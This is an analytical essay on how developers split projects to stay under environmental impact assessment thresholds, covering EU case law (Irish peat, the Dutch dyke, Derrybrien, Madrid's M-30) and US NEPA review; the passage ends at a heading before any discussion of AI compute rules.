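# Project splitting and cumulative assessment under environmental impact thresholds, and what they offer for AI training-compute rules

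## How size thresholds for environmental assessment work, and how projects are split

An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study of a project's likely effects on its surroundings, which the developer must complete before the authorities may permit the work. The United States introduced the idea with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law on 1 January 1970, and the European Union adopted its first directive on the subject in 1985. Legislatures don't want to require a study for every minor project, so the law has to specify which projects need one. One common way is to set a threshold, which is a size in hectares, kilometres or megawatts at which the duty begins.

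A developer whose project is above the threshold has a reason to present it as several projects that are each below it. This is called project splitting, though European lawyers also call it salami slicing and Americans call it segmentation. Laws on artificial intelligence have begun to use similar thresholds, based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Because AI developers often train models in stages, these laws also raise the question of which stages to count together.

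### What an assessment involves and what it costs

The European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), substantially amended in 2014, defines an assessment as a process with five parts. The developer writes a report on the project, its likely significant effects, measures to reduce them and the reasonable alternatives studied. The permitting authority then consults other public bodies and the public, which has at least 30 days to consider the report. Finally, the authority examines the information it has received, reaches a reasoned conclusion about the effects, and incorporates that conclusion into its decision.

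The fullest recent source on how long assessments take is the European Commission's *Collection of information and data on the implementation* (2024), which three consultancies compiled from questionnaires to all 27 member states and from 23 case studies. It puts the average at 20.6 months. This is only a rough estimate, because it adds up separate averages for six stages, and different groups of countries reported each stage. Only four countries reported an average for the last stage, consent. A 2010 study that asked different questions arrived at 11.3 months, so some of the apparent doubling may come from the method.

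Most of the countries that answered put the developer's cost for an assessment between €10,000 and €92,000, while Denmark put it at €130,000 to €400,000. This is a small share of what the projects themselves cost. Assessing an 8 km section of Croatian highway cost about €42,000, or 0.043% of the project's cost, and none of the seven developers who gave a percentage reported more than 0.5%.

So the fee is a poor reason to split a highway, and avoiding delay is a better one. The developer of a geothermal plant in Slovakia paid about €30,000 for its assessment, but told the researchers that the length of the procedure had raised the cost of the whole project by 30%, because prices rose in the meantime. That is one developer's account of an unusually inflationary period, and the figure is probably at the high end. An assessment also exposes the project to objections, conditions and occasionally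 refusal. Cyprus, Greece, Poland and Slovakia all listed the power to impose conditions or reject a project as a benefit of the procedure, but a developer might well see it as a drawback.

### Two lists and a middle band

European law sorts projects into two annexes. Annex I lists projects that always need an assessment, including motorways, long-distance railways, airports with a runway of 2,100 metres or more, and roads of four or more lanes that run for at least 10 km. Annex II is a longer list of generally less harmful projects, including wind farms, housing estates, shopping centres and smaller roads. Each member state decides which of these need an assessment by examining them case by case, setting its own thresholds or criteria, or combining the two. In countries with comparable recent figures, about 82% of assessed projects came from Annex II, so most opportunities for splitting are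 there too.

The case-by-case decision is called screening. The developer describes the project and its likely effects, and the authority checks the description against the criteria in Annex III, which cover the project's characteristics, location and potential impact. The authority then publishes its decision with the main reasons, normally within 90 days of receiving the full information. Screening is cheap by comparison, with the few countries that had figures reporting costs of €4,000 to €7,000. It took 3.7 months on average.

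Screening was also, for a long time, the weakest part of the system. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2012) attributed 69% of all infringements connected with EIA to failures in screening. Some states were putting trivial projects through full assessments while others let harmful ones escape. The 2014 amendment then obliged authorities to give reasons for their decisions. It also set out in the directive's main text that a state may fix two kinds of threshold: a lower one, below which a project needs neither screening nor assessment, and an upper one, above which assessment is automatic. The lower kind already had some basis in a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble) of the European Union's 2011 text, according to which states should not have to examine projects below their thresholds one by one.

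Fieldfisher Ireland's *Report on Thresholds and Criteria in Respect of Projects* (2025), which the law firm wrote for the Irish planning regulator, calls the two kinds exclusionary and inclusionary, and compares how seven jurisdictions use them. Ireland has only the upper kind, and its planners must take at least a preliminary look at every listed project below it. The Netherlands mostly decides case by case. Germany uses both kinds and sets them lower near sensitive sites. England has a lower threshold but, unlike Germany, also has what the firm calls a "safety net", a power to screen a project below the threshold if it might still do serious harm.

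For anyone worried about splitting, the safety net matters most, because without it a project just under the lower threshold escapes the system entirely. Fieldfisher Ireland thinks it prudent to have one. Lower thresholds exist because examining every project would waste authorities' time on a great many that would do no harm.

### How much doubt is enough

In the middle band, an authority has to decide on incomplete information. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Waltham Abbey Residents Association* (2025) settled how sure the authority must be before it lets a project proceed without an assessment. The case, C-41/24, concerned 123 apartments in Ballincollig, in the south of Ireland, about a quarter of the 500 dwellings above which Irish rules automatically require an assessment. The developer's screening report did not mention bats. A residents' association wrote to the planning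 board that people had seen bats on the site, that the site was close to a wildlife corridor along the river Lee, and that a 2016 study had found a diverse range of species there. The board did not ask the developer for more information and granted permission in September 2020, with a condition about the season for felling trees.

The Irish High Court asked whether the board had to remove all reasonable doubt about significant effects or only reach a reasonable decision on the documents it had. It thought the board would lose under the first standard but had an arguable case under the second.

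The Court of Justice took a position close to the first. An assessment is necessary whenever significant effects are probable or there is a risk of them, and such a risk exists if the authority cannot exclude it on objective evidence. Information from outsiders counts, even though the directive provides for no public consultation at this stage. If that information prevents the authority from ruling out significant effects beyond reasonable scientific doubt, the authority must ask the developer for more information before it decides. It may not order an assessment merely because the developer's file is incomplete, without first asking for more. If it can rule out significant effects on objective evidence, it may decide that no assessment is needed. The Court left the Irish judges to apply this test to the bats. It also repeated an earlier holding that a project can have significant effects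 by its nature, whatever its size.

The Irish law firm Philip Lee, which has represented the same planning board in other cases, finds the Court's reasoning thin. The Court took its standard from the rules on protected nature sites without explaining why it should govern screening in general, where the authority also has to consider things like landscape and cultural heritage. It is hard to say what "no reasonable scientific doubt" would mean for a landscape. The criticism seems fair for factors like these, though the standard works well enough for bats, noise and groundwater.

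The judgment helps less against splitting than one might hope. It resolves doubt in favour of assessment, but only doubt about the project as the developer has defined it. The standard also applies only when an authority screens the project, and no authority screens a section of road that falls below an exclusionary threshold in a country without a safety net.

### The American version

NEPA has no annexes. It applies to what federal agencies do, including the permits they issue and the projects they fund, and it requires a detailed statement for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". In practice there are three levels of review. At the bottom is the categorical exclusion: an agency decides in advance that a class of actions normally has no significant effect, and actions in that class then need no further study unless something unusual turns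 up. The upper two are set out by Behimer and Courchesne, in *NEPA Without CEQ*. An agency that is unsure about an action writes an environmental assessment, a fairly short document that ends either in a "finding of no significant impact", with reasons, or in a decision to go further. Going further means an environmental impact statement, which is the real counterpart of the European EIA. (The American "environmental assessment" is closer to a European screening, which causes endless confusion.)

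Impact statements, the top level of review, are rare and slow. They make up roughly one percent of NEPA reviews, according to the White House's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025), and those completed between 2021 and 2024 took a median of 2.4 years. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives 2.2 years for the 2024 statements alone. Overall, environmental review may well be rarely the main reason a project runs late, as the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours regulation, points out. But a developer deciding how to present its plans compares a short review with a long one, and other causes of delay don't change the difference between them.

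Whether a project needs a full statement depends on a judgment of significance, not on a fixed size such as a length in kilometres. Fixed numbers appear mainly at lower levels of review, in exclusions and general permits. The Forest Service, for example, long had an exclusion for felling live trees on up to 70 acres, and many of the Army Corps of Engineers' nationwide permits for work in wetlands and streams allow the loss of no more than half an acre. Splitting a project to fit under one of these limits works just like splitting in Europe. When a full statement is at stake, developers instead try to get a separate finding of no significant impact for each piece. A vague trigger is harder to avoid by keeping under a number, but whoever draws the boundary of the "action" largely decides what the agency will measure. American law therefore requires a single review to cover "connected actions".

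### Twelve kilometres of road

To illustrate the ways a project can be split, suppose a European country requires an environmental assessment for any two-lane road of 5 km or more and does not screen shorter ones. A developer wants to build a 12 km road.

| How the developer divides the road | What the authorities receive | Kilometres assessed |
|---|---|---|
| No division | One application for 12 km | 12 |
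| By length | Three applications for 4 km, on the same day | 0 |
| By time | 4.9 km now, 4.9 km in four years, 2.2 km in eight | 0 |
| Between companies | 4 km from each of three firms | 0 |
| Across a border | 7.5 km in one country, 4.5 km in its neighbour, which has the same rule | 7.5 |

Splitting the road by length requires three pieces, since two halves would be 6 km each and both would need an assessment. It is also the crudest method, because the same office handles all three applications and the roads join end to end. If the country did screen short roads, the developer would pay for three screenings, which would cost €12,000 to €21,000 at the prices above, as much as a cheap assessment. The developer would still save time, because the three screenings could run in parallel and finish in a few months, while a full assessment takes twenty.

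Splitting a project over time is harder to police. By the time the developer submits the third application, the first section of road has been in use for years. The developer may also be honest: in the first year it may not have had the money for the rest, or known whether anyone would use the road. European law might soon become more lenient about this pattern. According to the European Parliament's *Speeding-up environmental assessments (Omnibus VIII on environmental legislation)*, a Commission proposal from December 2025 would require only screening for changes and extensions to existing projects, and reserve full assessment for major works whose risks are similar to or greater than those of the original. That wording would give developers a reason to build the largest piece first, since later pieces would then be less likely to need full assessment. It was still a proposal in July 2026,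 when Gómez-Acebo & Pombo's *Omnibus VIII package to simplify environmental legislation* (2026) appeared.

When three companies each apply to build a road, the regulator cannot tell from the applications whether they are subsidiaries of one parent or unrelated firms. A rule that adds up only the projects of a single applicant misses a project split among subsidiaries, but one that ignores who is applying also catches unrelated firms that have not split anything.

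Splitting the 12 km road at a single border still leaves one piece at least 6 km long, which is over the threshold. The developer would have to cut the longer piece again, giving lengths of 3.75 km, 3.75 km and 4.5 km, to bring every piece below the threshold. Most projects divided at borders are split because a permitting authority's powers stop there, not to evade assessment. The Commission's case studies include the 51 km Italian section of a power line to Austria and the 380 km Finnish section of one to Sweden, both of which were assessed as Annex I projects in their own right. Article 7 of the directive requires states to inform and consult each other about significant effects across the border, but it contains no rule for adding together the lengths on each side.

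### One project, or several with a common effect

There are two legal responses to project splitting, and people often confuse them. The first is a single-project test, which determines whether formally separate proposals are legally one project. If they are, the authority adds up their lengths, gets 12 km, and requires an assessment of the whole road before construction starts. The second is cumulative assessment, in which the three roads remain separate projects of 4 km each, but whoever examines one must consider its effects in combination with those of the others.

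Annex III addresses each in consecutive lines. In the version that the European Union adopted in 2014, the authority must consider "the size and design of the whole project" and then "cumulation with other existing and/or approved projects". The earlier text had only "the size of the project" and "the cumulation with other projects". Adding "whole" plainly helps an authority that suspects splitting. Adding "existing and/or approved" may make splitting harder to address, at least on a literal reading. Suppose that the country does screen the three 4 km applications, one after another. When the authority screens the first, no other part of the road exists or has approval, so there is nothing to cumulate. It can count 4 km of other road with the second application and 8 km with the third. It therefore considers the full road only at the third application, when it has already approved two thirds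 of it.

The two answers also apply at different points in the procedure. A single-project test changes the number that the authority compares with the threshold. Cumulation is ordinarily considered during a screening or an assessment, so it has no effect on a project that never reaches either. In the invented country, with its hard limit of 5 km, any number of 4 km roads could be approved without anyone considering their combined effect. Legislators can prevent this by applying the threshold to the combined size of projects, as Austria has done. Courts can also forbid thresholds that allow it, as the Court of Justice did in a case about Irish peat extraction. The directive gives courts a basis for doing so, because states must take the Annex III criteria into account when they set thresholds.

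Cumulative assessment is clearly the better instrument for unrelated neighbouring projects. Four quarries on one river will silt it up whoever owns them, and it would be odd to make one owner answer for the full plans of the other three. But when a single road is split into sections, cumulative assessment comes too late. The directive requires the developer to describe the reasonable alternatives it has studied, and gives the public a right to comment "when all options are open". An assessment of the last 4 km can take full account of the traffic and noise from the first 8 km, but by then the route can no longer be changed.

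## Irish peat extraction and the EU rule against splitting

In the 1990s, Ireland regulated its bogs, forests and farmland in much the same way as the imaginary country with a hard 5 km limit. A peat company that kept its site below 50 hectares needed neither an assessment nor a screening, however many other companies were cutting peat nearby. The European Commission first wrote to Ireland about its assessment rules in 1989 and took the country to court in 1996. In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), case C-392/96, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a state which sets a size threshold must also ensure that splitting projects does not defeat the purpose of the law.

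### What happened below the thresholds

The Commission challenged four Irish thresholds, with evidence of what developers and farmers were doing below each one.

| Kind of project | Size that triggered an assessment | The Commission's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Peat extraction | 50 ha | At least 49 producers, and not one assessment |
| New forest | 70 ha (200 ha before 1996) | Planting on Pettigo Plateau, an intact blanket bog of about 2,097 ha |
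| Land reclamation | 100 ha | 59 recent sites in the Burren, 256 ha in all |
| Intensive farming of uncultivated land | 100 ha | 60,000 ha in the west degraded by sheep |

The Burren is an area of bare limestone in County Clare, rich in rare plants and ancient remains. Landowners had levelled the rock with bulldozers, cleared the hazel scrub and sown pasture, destroying holy wells and old field systems. The average site measured a little over 4 hectares, less than a twentieth of the threshold, but together the sites covered two and a half times the threshold.

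Peat extraction does permanent damage because the bog must be drained first. The mosses that form the peat die, the ground shrinks, and trees eventually grow there. In 1994, a company began cutting peat at Clonfinane bog in County Tipperary, which the state had earmarked for a nature reserve network. The company needed no assessment because the cutting covered less than 50 hectares. By the time anyone asked about an assessment, in 1996, it covered more than 50. That same year, the Commission approved a grant of ECU 344,000 to preserve Clonfinane and the neighbouring bog.

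The forestry threshold already had an aggregation rule. Ireland added each new plantation to any adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years, and compared the total with 70 hectares. An applicant who planted 40 hectares, and another 40 next door two years later, would need an assessment for the second planting. If a neighbour planted the second 40, or the applicant waited four years, the first 40 would not count. The Commission objected that several developers could between them cover a whole proposed conservation area with trees while each stayed within the 70-hectare threshold.

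### Ireland's defence

Ireland mainly argued that nobody had shown any actual abuse. It said the directive let states use thresholds, and that a theoretical possibility of misuse could not make them unlawful. It added that European law had required states to consider the cumulation of projects only since an amendment of March 1997, after the case began. It also objected that the Burren study was unpublished and that losing some 250 hectares out of 30,000 was not significant.

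Ireland argued that conservation law already protected the valuable bogs. It said the 50-hectare threshold was meant to separate commercial peat extraction from the traditional cutting of turf for household use, because the cost of an assessment would have ended that practice. Outside court, a ministerial statement to the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (1997), cited a Commission report as evidence that Ireland's thresholds were stricter than those in member states generally.

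The point about turf has some merit, since an assessment would cost more than a small plot could earn. But it supports an exemption for household cutting, not for a 49-hectare bog, which is more than any household needs.

### The Dutch dyke

The Court of Justice of the European Union had laid the basis for the Irish ruling three years earlier, in *Aannemersbedrijf P.K. Kraaijeveld BV e.a. v Gedeputeerde Staten van Zuid-Holland* (1996), case C-72/95. Kraaijeveld was a waterworks contractor in the Dutch town of Sliedrecht, and a planned dyke would have cut it off from navigable water. Dutch law required an assessment only for dykes at least 5 km long with a cross-section of at least 250 square metres. According to the company and the Commission, no river dyke project in the country met those criteria.

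The Commission argued that thresholds were only an aid and that authorities still had to examine every project below them. The Court rejected this because states would then have no reason to set thresholds. Article 4(2) of the directive lets states set thresholds for Annex II projects, but the Court found a limit in Article 2(1), which requires an assessment of any project likely to have significant effects because of its nature, size or location. A state therefore exceeds its discretion if it sets a threshold so high that, in practice, it exempts all projects of a type in advance.

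The one exception is that the state may exempt the whole type if all the excluded projects, "when viewed as a whole", are unlikely to have significant effects. The phrase could mean either that projects of this type are generally harmless or that their combined effect is harmless. The difference mattered a great deal for 59 clearings in the Burren, though hardly at all for one dyke in Sliedrecht.

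### How the Court reached its rule

In the Irish case, the Court of Justice first held that the Commission did not have to prove abuse. The Commission alleged that Ireland had put the directive into national law badly, and the wording of Irish law was enough to establish that. The Commission did not have to wait for damage, especially under a directive meant to prevent pollution at source. It could therefore use uninvestigated complaints about particular bogs as illustrations.

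The Court then applied the limit from Kraaijeveld to thresholds based on size alone. Since Article 2(1) names nature and location as well as size, a state that considers only size exceeds its discretion. A small project can do serious harm in a sensitive place, and planting trees on active blanket bog destroys the bog at any scale. The Court suggested that states could instead set several thresholds according to a project's nature or location. It rejected the argument that conservation law made assessment unnecessary, because nothing in the directive excludes areas that other European rules protect.

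Finally, the Court held that a state effectively exempts a whole type of project if it sets a size criterion without guarding against splitting. The reasoning seems to be that a developer can cut almost any project into small enough pieces, so a threshold without this safeguard might exempt everything. This goes well beyond Kraaijeveld, where the complaint was that the threshold was too high. Ireland could not have fixed this problem by lowering its threshold from 50 hectares to 30, unless the excluded projects were harmless in combination.

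Most of the evidence for this step concerned cumulative effects rather than splitting in the ordinary sense. The Court pointed to separate forestry developers working close together and to the combined effect of many clearings in the Burren, but did not find that anyone had divided a larger plan. It treated cumulative effects and evasion together, which may be untidy but was useful. As a result, Ireland's forestry rule failed even though it added up one applicant's adjacent planting, because it ignored planting by neighbours.

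The Court accepted that sheep farming had grown without restraint, but the Commission lost this part of its case because it had not shown that the farming was a "project" as the directive defines the term. The rule against splitting applies only to projects, so the judgment did not cover the largest area of damaged land in the case.

### What the rule leaves open

The rule binds the state that sets the threshold. A peat company on 45 hectares had done what Irish law required, and the judgment did not combine its site with the next company's into one project. Under Kraaijeveld, when a threshold is unlawful, the authorities must make sure that projects are individually examined for significant effects and, where necessary, assessed. WLR Daily's *Salzburger Flughafen GmbH v Umweltsenat* (2013) summarises a later Austrian case in which the Court confirmed that this duty has direct effect, meaning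 that it applies even if national law does not yet provide for it.

The EU rule against splitting doesn't require proof of what a developer intended. The defendant was a state and the charge concerned its legislation, so the judges had no reason to ask why a company had stayed below 50 hectares. This is a strength, because a test of intent would not have covered the Burren, where the landowners probably had no common plan.

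However, the judgment gives no method for adding projects together. It does not specify how close together two sites must be, how many years to look back, or whether a peat site and a forest on the same bog count towards one total. It also does not settle who should bear the burden when the fourth of four unrelated developers takes the total over the threshold. The graded thresholds the Court suggested deal with sensitive locations but not with splitting, since a developer can divide a project to stay under a 5-hectare limit just as it can with a 50-hectare one. Member states had to work out the rest themselves, and Austria adopted an explicit formula. The Court returned to the subject when Madrid rebuilt its ring road in sections.

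### Farms, and a safety net with a hole in it

Ireland responded by lowering its thresholds, but slowly. In July 2003 the Commission asked the Court to fine Ireland €21,600 a day for failing to comply, according to a ministerial statement to the Oireachtas (2005). The minister reported that new regulations generally exempted peat extraction only below 10 hectares. The Irish Times' *Ireland faces EU fines over protection of bogs* reported the Commission's view that about 45,000 hectares of sensitive peatland needed further measures, because Irish law still did not ensure that all harmful extraction below 10 hectares was assessed. The Commission eventually withdrew its request for fines.

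By then the European Commission had begun another case against Ireland, about farmland, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2008 (*Commission of the European Communities v Ireland*, case C-66/06). The main threshold for projects that restructure farms, typically by merging fields, was 100 hectares. The average Irish field measures about 2.4 hectares, so a farmer could merge some 40 fields, and remove the hedgerows between them, without an assessment.

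This time Irish planning authorities had the power to demand an assessment below the threshold, but the Court found this inadequate because an authority could use the power only if it knew about the project beforehand. In practice, that meant someone had to have applied for permission, and Irish law exempted many of these farm projects from needing it. The exemption had exceptions, but most of them depended on what the local development plan happened to protect. The ruling was mainly about the nature and location of projects, but the point about knowledge matters just as much for splitting, because an authority can't add up projects it doesn't know about.

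Ireland did not change the law until September 2011. Its new rules lowered the thresholds substantially and required farmers to notify the authorities before starting work. The Commission asked for a lump sum of about €4.4 million for the delay. In *European Commission v Ireland* (case C-279/11), the Court of Justice of the European Union set it at €1.5 million. The court counted Ireland's repeated breaches against it but allowed for the economic crisis, which had reduced the country's ability to pay.

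### Derrybrien

The penalties were much larger for Derrybrien, a wind farm in County Galway that went ahead without any assessment. It had 70 turbines and was the largest wind farm in Ireland. According to the European Commission's *Environmental impact assessment*, the builders dug out peat up to 5.5 metres deep on a mountaintop, which caused a 2 km landslide in October 2003. The landslide killed about 50,000 fish in a nearby river, according to the law journal article *Immovable object meets irresistible force*.

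In July 2008, the Court of Justice of the European Union found Ireland in breach in case C-215/06. It also condemned "retention permission", an Irish procedure that let developers build first and get full permission afterwards. Developers often used it in ordinary circumstances, and the Court thought it might encourage them not to check whether a project needed an assessment. The procedure would also encourage splitting, since a developer who failed to avoid an assessment by dividing a project could apply for permission late.

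Ireland created a procedure for assessing such projects retrospectively, but neither the authorities nor the operator, a subsidiary of the state-owned electricity company, used it for Derrybrien. The Commission went back to court. It asked for €1,343.20 a day up to the new judgment, about €5.6 million in total, and €12,264 a day after that, according to the opening of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Commission v Ireland* (2019), case C-261/18. The Court ordered Ireland to pay a lump sum of €5 million and €15,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to its press release, *Ireland is ordered to pay pecuniary penalties for failing to comply* (2019). Ireland had argued that the permissions were final and could no longer be challenged. The Court answered that their finality did not make them lawful under the directive, and that an assessment was still due even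 though the turbines were running.

The daily payments ended when the planning board refused permission in February 2022. Ireland had paid €15.98 million by December 2022, according to a ministerial statement to the Oireachtas (2022). The Department of Housing, Local Government and Heritage's *European Commission confirms closing of Derrybrien infringement case* gives the final instalment as €1.245 million, which brings the total to €17.225 million. The wind farm closed in March 2022, more than eighteen years after the landslide.

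These sums are a poor guide to what a developer risks by splitting a project, because the State paid them, and for ignoring a judgment for eleven years rather than for the original omission. The operator lost the wind farm, which is a much stronger deterrent if developers expect the same to happen to them.

### The bogs again

In June 2026 the Commission again referred Ireland to the Court over peat. According to the European Commission's *Commission decides to refer Ireland to the Court of Justice*, the dispute goes back to the 1999 ruling, and Ireland had changed its legislation but had not enforced it. The state-owned peat company has stopped extracting peat, and since 2020 Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency has pursued private operators on sites above 50 hectares. Significant cutting continues without permission or assessment, especially on sites below 50 hectares, where local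 authorities are responsible for enforcement. Commercial operators without permits export 370,000 tonnes a year, worth about €40 million, according to The Irish Times' *EU is taking Ireland to court over failure to stop illegal peat extraction* (2026).

The old threshold has gone, but 50 hectares still marks a boundary in practice, so a company that wants to avoid the national agency has the same reason to keep its sites small as it had in 1994. The other half of Ireland's old defence was that conservation law would protect the best bogs. But the European Commission's *Commission to refer Ireland to the Court of Justice* (2024) reports that the Commission referred Ireland to the Court over that too, because Ireland had no effective system for protecting its blanket bog sites.

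### Would a green zone reopen the gap?

Ireland is considering lower thresholds for parts of its planning system, below which projects would not need screening. In 2026 the housing department consulted the public on this "traffic-light" approach, which goes back to a study for the department, *Environment Impact Assessment Traffic Lights Study* (McCormack, 2022). Red projects would be assessed automatically, orange projects would be screened, and green projects would need neither. The main purpose is to spare people with small domestic projects the cost of preparing screening information. Slovenia already uses all three categories for housing, with thresholds at 2 and 10 hectares.

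European law allows a green zone within the limit set by Article 2(1), but McCormack's method does not fit that limit well. The study searched thousands of planning applications for a size below which all projects, or at least a large majority, were unlikely to have significant effects. The exception in Kraaijeveld requires the excluded projects to be judged as a whole, whereas a review of applications one at a time could pass every clearing in the Burren without considering their combined effect.

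Fieldfisher Ireland identified seven possible systems, examined four in detail and recommended none of them. It stresses the risk that a small project will harm a sensitive site or a protected species, and its safety net is a sensible answer to that risk. The net catches splitting only if officials notice that several harmless-looking applications are parts of one project. This is at least easier for housing than for farmland, because the planning authority receives an application for each piece.

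How much a green zone would matter depends mostly on where the line is. Suppose Ireland kept automatic assessment for more than 500 homes and copied England's lower line of 150 for the green zone. A developer with 600 homes could submit five applications for 120 each and, without a safety net, face no screening. Under the present rules, planners would at least look at each application. If the line were 10 homes, the developer would need 60 applications, and it would be obvious that they were one project. A low line would also still protect the householders the department wants the change to help.

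In December 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the rules for extensions. If the proposal becomes law, a peat site like Clonfinane, which began below the threshold and grew past it, might never face a full assessment. The 1999 rule against splitting rests on Article 2(1), though, so it should survive any reform that doesn't change that article.

In Ireland, section 225 of the Planning and Development Act 2024 allows the minister to set the new thresholds. According to Fieldfisher Ireland, it also provides for a basic check on some projects below a threshold, in which the authority examines their "nature and location". That wording does not expressly require an official with the third application for 120 homes to count the first two.

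## The Madrid ring road and other long routes cut into sections

The Irish peat case established that a state must not let project splitting defeat the directive's purpose, but it left open how to tell when several projects belong together. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gave a partial answer nine years later, after Madrid had rebuilt its inner ring road, the M-30. The road is 32.5 km long and about 800,000 people live inside it, according to the Spanish judge Gudin in *Environmental Impact Assessment Preliminary Ruling CJUE*.

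In February 2004 the Spanish government approved the transfer of the M-30 to the city of Madrid, which changed the road's legal status from a bypass to an urban road. The city then began Madrid Calle 30, a scheme that covered almost the whole ring. It put long stretches underground, dug a new bypass in the south, rebuilt junctions and added lanes in places. The law professor Fortes Martín (2011) reports in *Jurisprudencia ambiental en la Comunidad de Madrid* that the city did all of this without an environmental assessment.

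### Fifteen sub-projects and an "urban road"

Madrid had divided its ring road scheme into 15 sub-projects. Regional rules required an assessment for work on more than 5 km of existing road. According to the CJEU's *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008), case C-142/07, only one of the 15 exceeded that limit, although the scheme as a whole far exceeded it. By some estimates, the scheme would increase traffic by nearly 25%, although the city said it wanted to reduce congestion and accidents, not add capacity.

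In January 2005 the city approved five of the sub-projects. Four were tunnel sections along the river Manzanares, each starting where the previous one ended, and the fifth was a tunnel under the Avenida de Portugal. Ecologistas en Acción-CODA, which the news site edie describes as an alliance of more than 300 environmental groups, challenged the approval. In January 2007 the Madrid judge hearing the case asked the Court of Justice whether the directive required an assessment.

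Splitting doesn't fully explain the lack of an assessment, because the sub-project above 5 km wasn't assessed either. The city's main defence was that the M-30 was an urban road. The directive lists motorways, express roads and roads, but not urban roads, and Spanish law had copied its wording. Several Spanish courts had accepted this defence because the road ran through the city, belonged to it and mainly served local journeys. On that view, the city could have rebuilt all 32.5 km as one project without an assessment.

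The Court of Justice rejected the defence. The directive follows a 1975 agreement on international traffic in defining an express road as a road for motor vehicles only, which drivers enter at interchanges or controlled junctions and where they may not stop or park on the carriageway. A city road can fit that description. The environmental groups said, and nobody disputed, that the M-30 had no traffic lights, pavements or bus stops. The Court added that rebuilding a road can count as constructing one if the work is equivalent to construction in size and manner.

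This matters for splitting because Annex I lists motorways and express roads without a minimum length. If the Madrid judge found that the M-30 was an express road and that the works amounted to construction, every piece would need an assessment, however short, and the city would have gained nothing by dividing the road. The 5 km threshold, and whether to add the pieces together, mattered only if the judge classified the road differently.

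The Court also held that an authority must consider the effects of using the finished road as well as those of building it, so the extra traffic had to be considered. The city had argued that the scheme would benefit the environment. The Court found this irrelevant to whether an assessment was necessary, which seems right, since the assessment is how the public would find out whether the scheme had that benefit.

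### Proximity, similarity and interaction

On splitting, the Court repeated its Irish rule and noted that the sub-projects were all part of Madrid Calle 30. It then told the Madrid judge to decide whether to deal with them together, in particular because of their "geographical proximity, their similarities and their interactions". It did not define or rank these three factors, and the words "in particular" allow for others.

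The Court did not apply the factors itself, but the city's own list of sub-projects shows how they might work.

| Two of the sub-projects | Proximity | Similarity | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left and right carriageways of the southern bypass | Parallel | Almost the same work | Each carries one direction of the same traffic |
| The river tunnels on either side of the San Isidro bridge | End to end | The same kind of work | Same traffic, same river and groundwater |
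| A river tunnel and the junction with the Avenida de América | Opposite sides of the ring | A tunnel and a road junction | Some shared traffic |

For the first two pairs, all three factors support the same conclusion. The southern bypass also suggests that the city had ordinary reasons for some of the divisions. Making each carriageway a separate project doesn't shorten either one, so it would have been an odd way to stay under a length threshold. A more likely reason is that separate groups of contractors worked on the two tunnels.

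The junction is harder to include because it is close to the river tunnels only in that it is on the same ring, and the work is quite different. The case for including it is based on traffic, since drivers use the M-30 as one road and widening one junction sends more cars to the next. The 25% estimate was for the whole scheme, and an authority looking at a single junction could not work out its share.

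Interaction is probably the most useful of the three factors, because it covers effects that an authority would miss by looking at the pieces separately. The river authority recognised this before the city approved the tunnels, and in 2004 it asked for studies of the river and groundwater along the whole stretch that the city had divided into four tunnel projects. Similarity is the weakest factor, since two similar quarries may be unrelated, and a dam and its access road clearly belong together even though they look nothing alike.

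None of the factors concerns who the developer is or what it intended. The city told the Madrid judge that it had never meant to avoid the directive, but under this test the judge would not need to decide whether that was true. The test could therefore apply to a road divided among subsidiaries, but also to unrelated companies with similar neighbouring projects. The Court did not explain how to tell these cases apart, and the problem didn't arise in Madrid because there was one developer and one named scheme.

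"Dealing with them together" is also ambiguous: it could mean a single-project test or a cumulative assessment. Only a single-project test would have brought the short sections over Madrid's 5 km threshold, but later cases have developed cumulative assessment. Training slides by Kyriazopoulou (2016), in *ECJ Cases, part 2*, set the Madrid judgment beside a later one about Bulgarian wind farms, C-141/14, in which the Court held that an authority screening a project must examine its potential impact jointly with other projects. It was not enough for the Bulgarian authorities simply to state that there would be no cumulative effects.

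### A ruling about a finished road

The Court of Justice gave its judgment in July 2008, about a year after the city had finished the works. The European Commission had opened infringement proceedings in April 2006, according to *Schriftelijke vraag E-6095/08*, a written question from the Spanish MEP Carnero González (2008). In January 2007 the city agreed to carry out environmental studies of the completed sub-projects and to assess the ones it had not yet built. It also withdrew its approval of three sub-projects it had not started.

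A consultancy assessed all 15 completed sub-projects for the city in a single study so that it could look for combined effects worse than the sum of the individual ones. The summary, *Estudio ambiental de los proyectos ejecutados de remodelación de la M-30* (February 2008), is available from the European Investment Bank (EIB). The consultants found that air quality, noise and the landscape had improved. They rated the felling of trees and the damage to archaeological remains as moderate, but described the archaeological damage as irreversible. They recommended two years of monitoring and saw no need for specific corrective measures.

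Because the road was finished, the consultants could compare conditions before, during and after construction, whereas an ordinary assessment can only predict how conditions will change. But the city was studying its own work after completing it, so the findings could not affect where the tunnels went, and the public had no chance to comment while other options were open.

After the Court's ruling, the Madrid judge annulled all five sub-projects in the case. The city appealed, and the regional high court had to decide whether the city's late study made up for the omission. In other M-30 cases in 2007 and 2008, the same court had held that the claimants already had what they wanted, because the city was now studying the effects. On 11 February 2011 the court changed its position and, as Fortes Martín explains, treated the late study as an admission that the city had broken the law. To make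 the approvals valid, the city would have had to complete an assessment, adapt the projects to the results and then formally confirm them. The city had not done this, and the court dismissed its appeal.

By then, the tunnels had been in use for more than three years, and they stayed open. The campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) had predicted this in 2008, when it called the ruling a precedent that was of little use to the M-30 itself. The case had more effect on work still in progress. T&E's *EIA for urban roads* reported delays on the northern stretch after one of the Court's advisers published an opinion against the city, a few months before the judgment.

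Builders finished the 15 sub-projects in less than three years, while the litigation over five of them took about six years. An average assessment takes about 20 months, so a city that wanted a road quickly could conclude that it was better to build first, particularly as the annulment did not close the road.

### Thirteen kilometres of a railway

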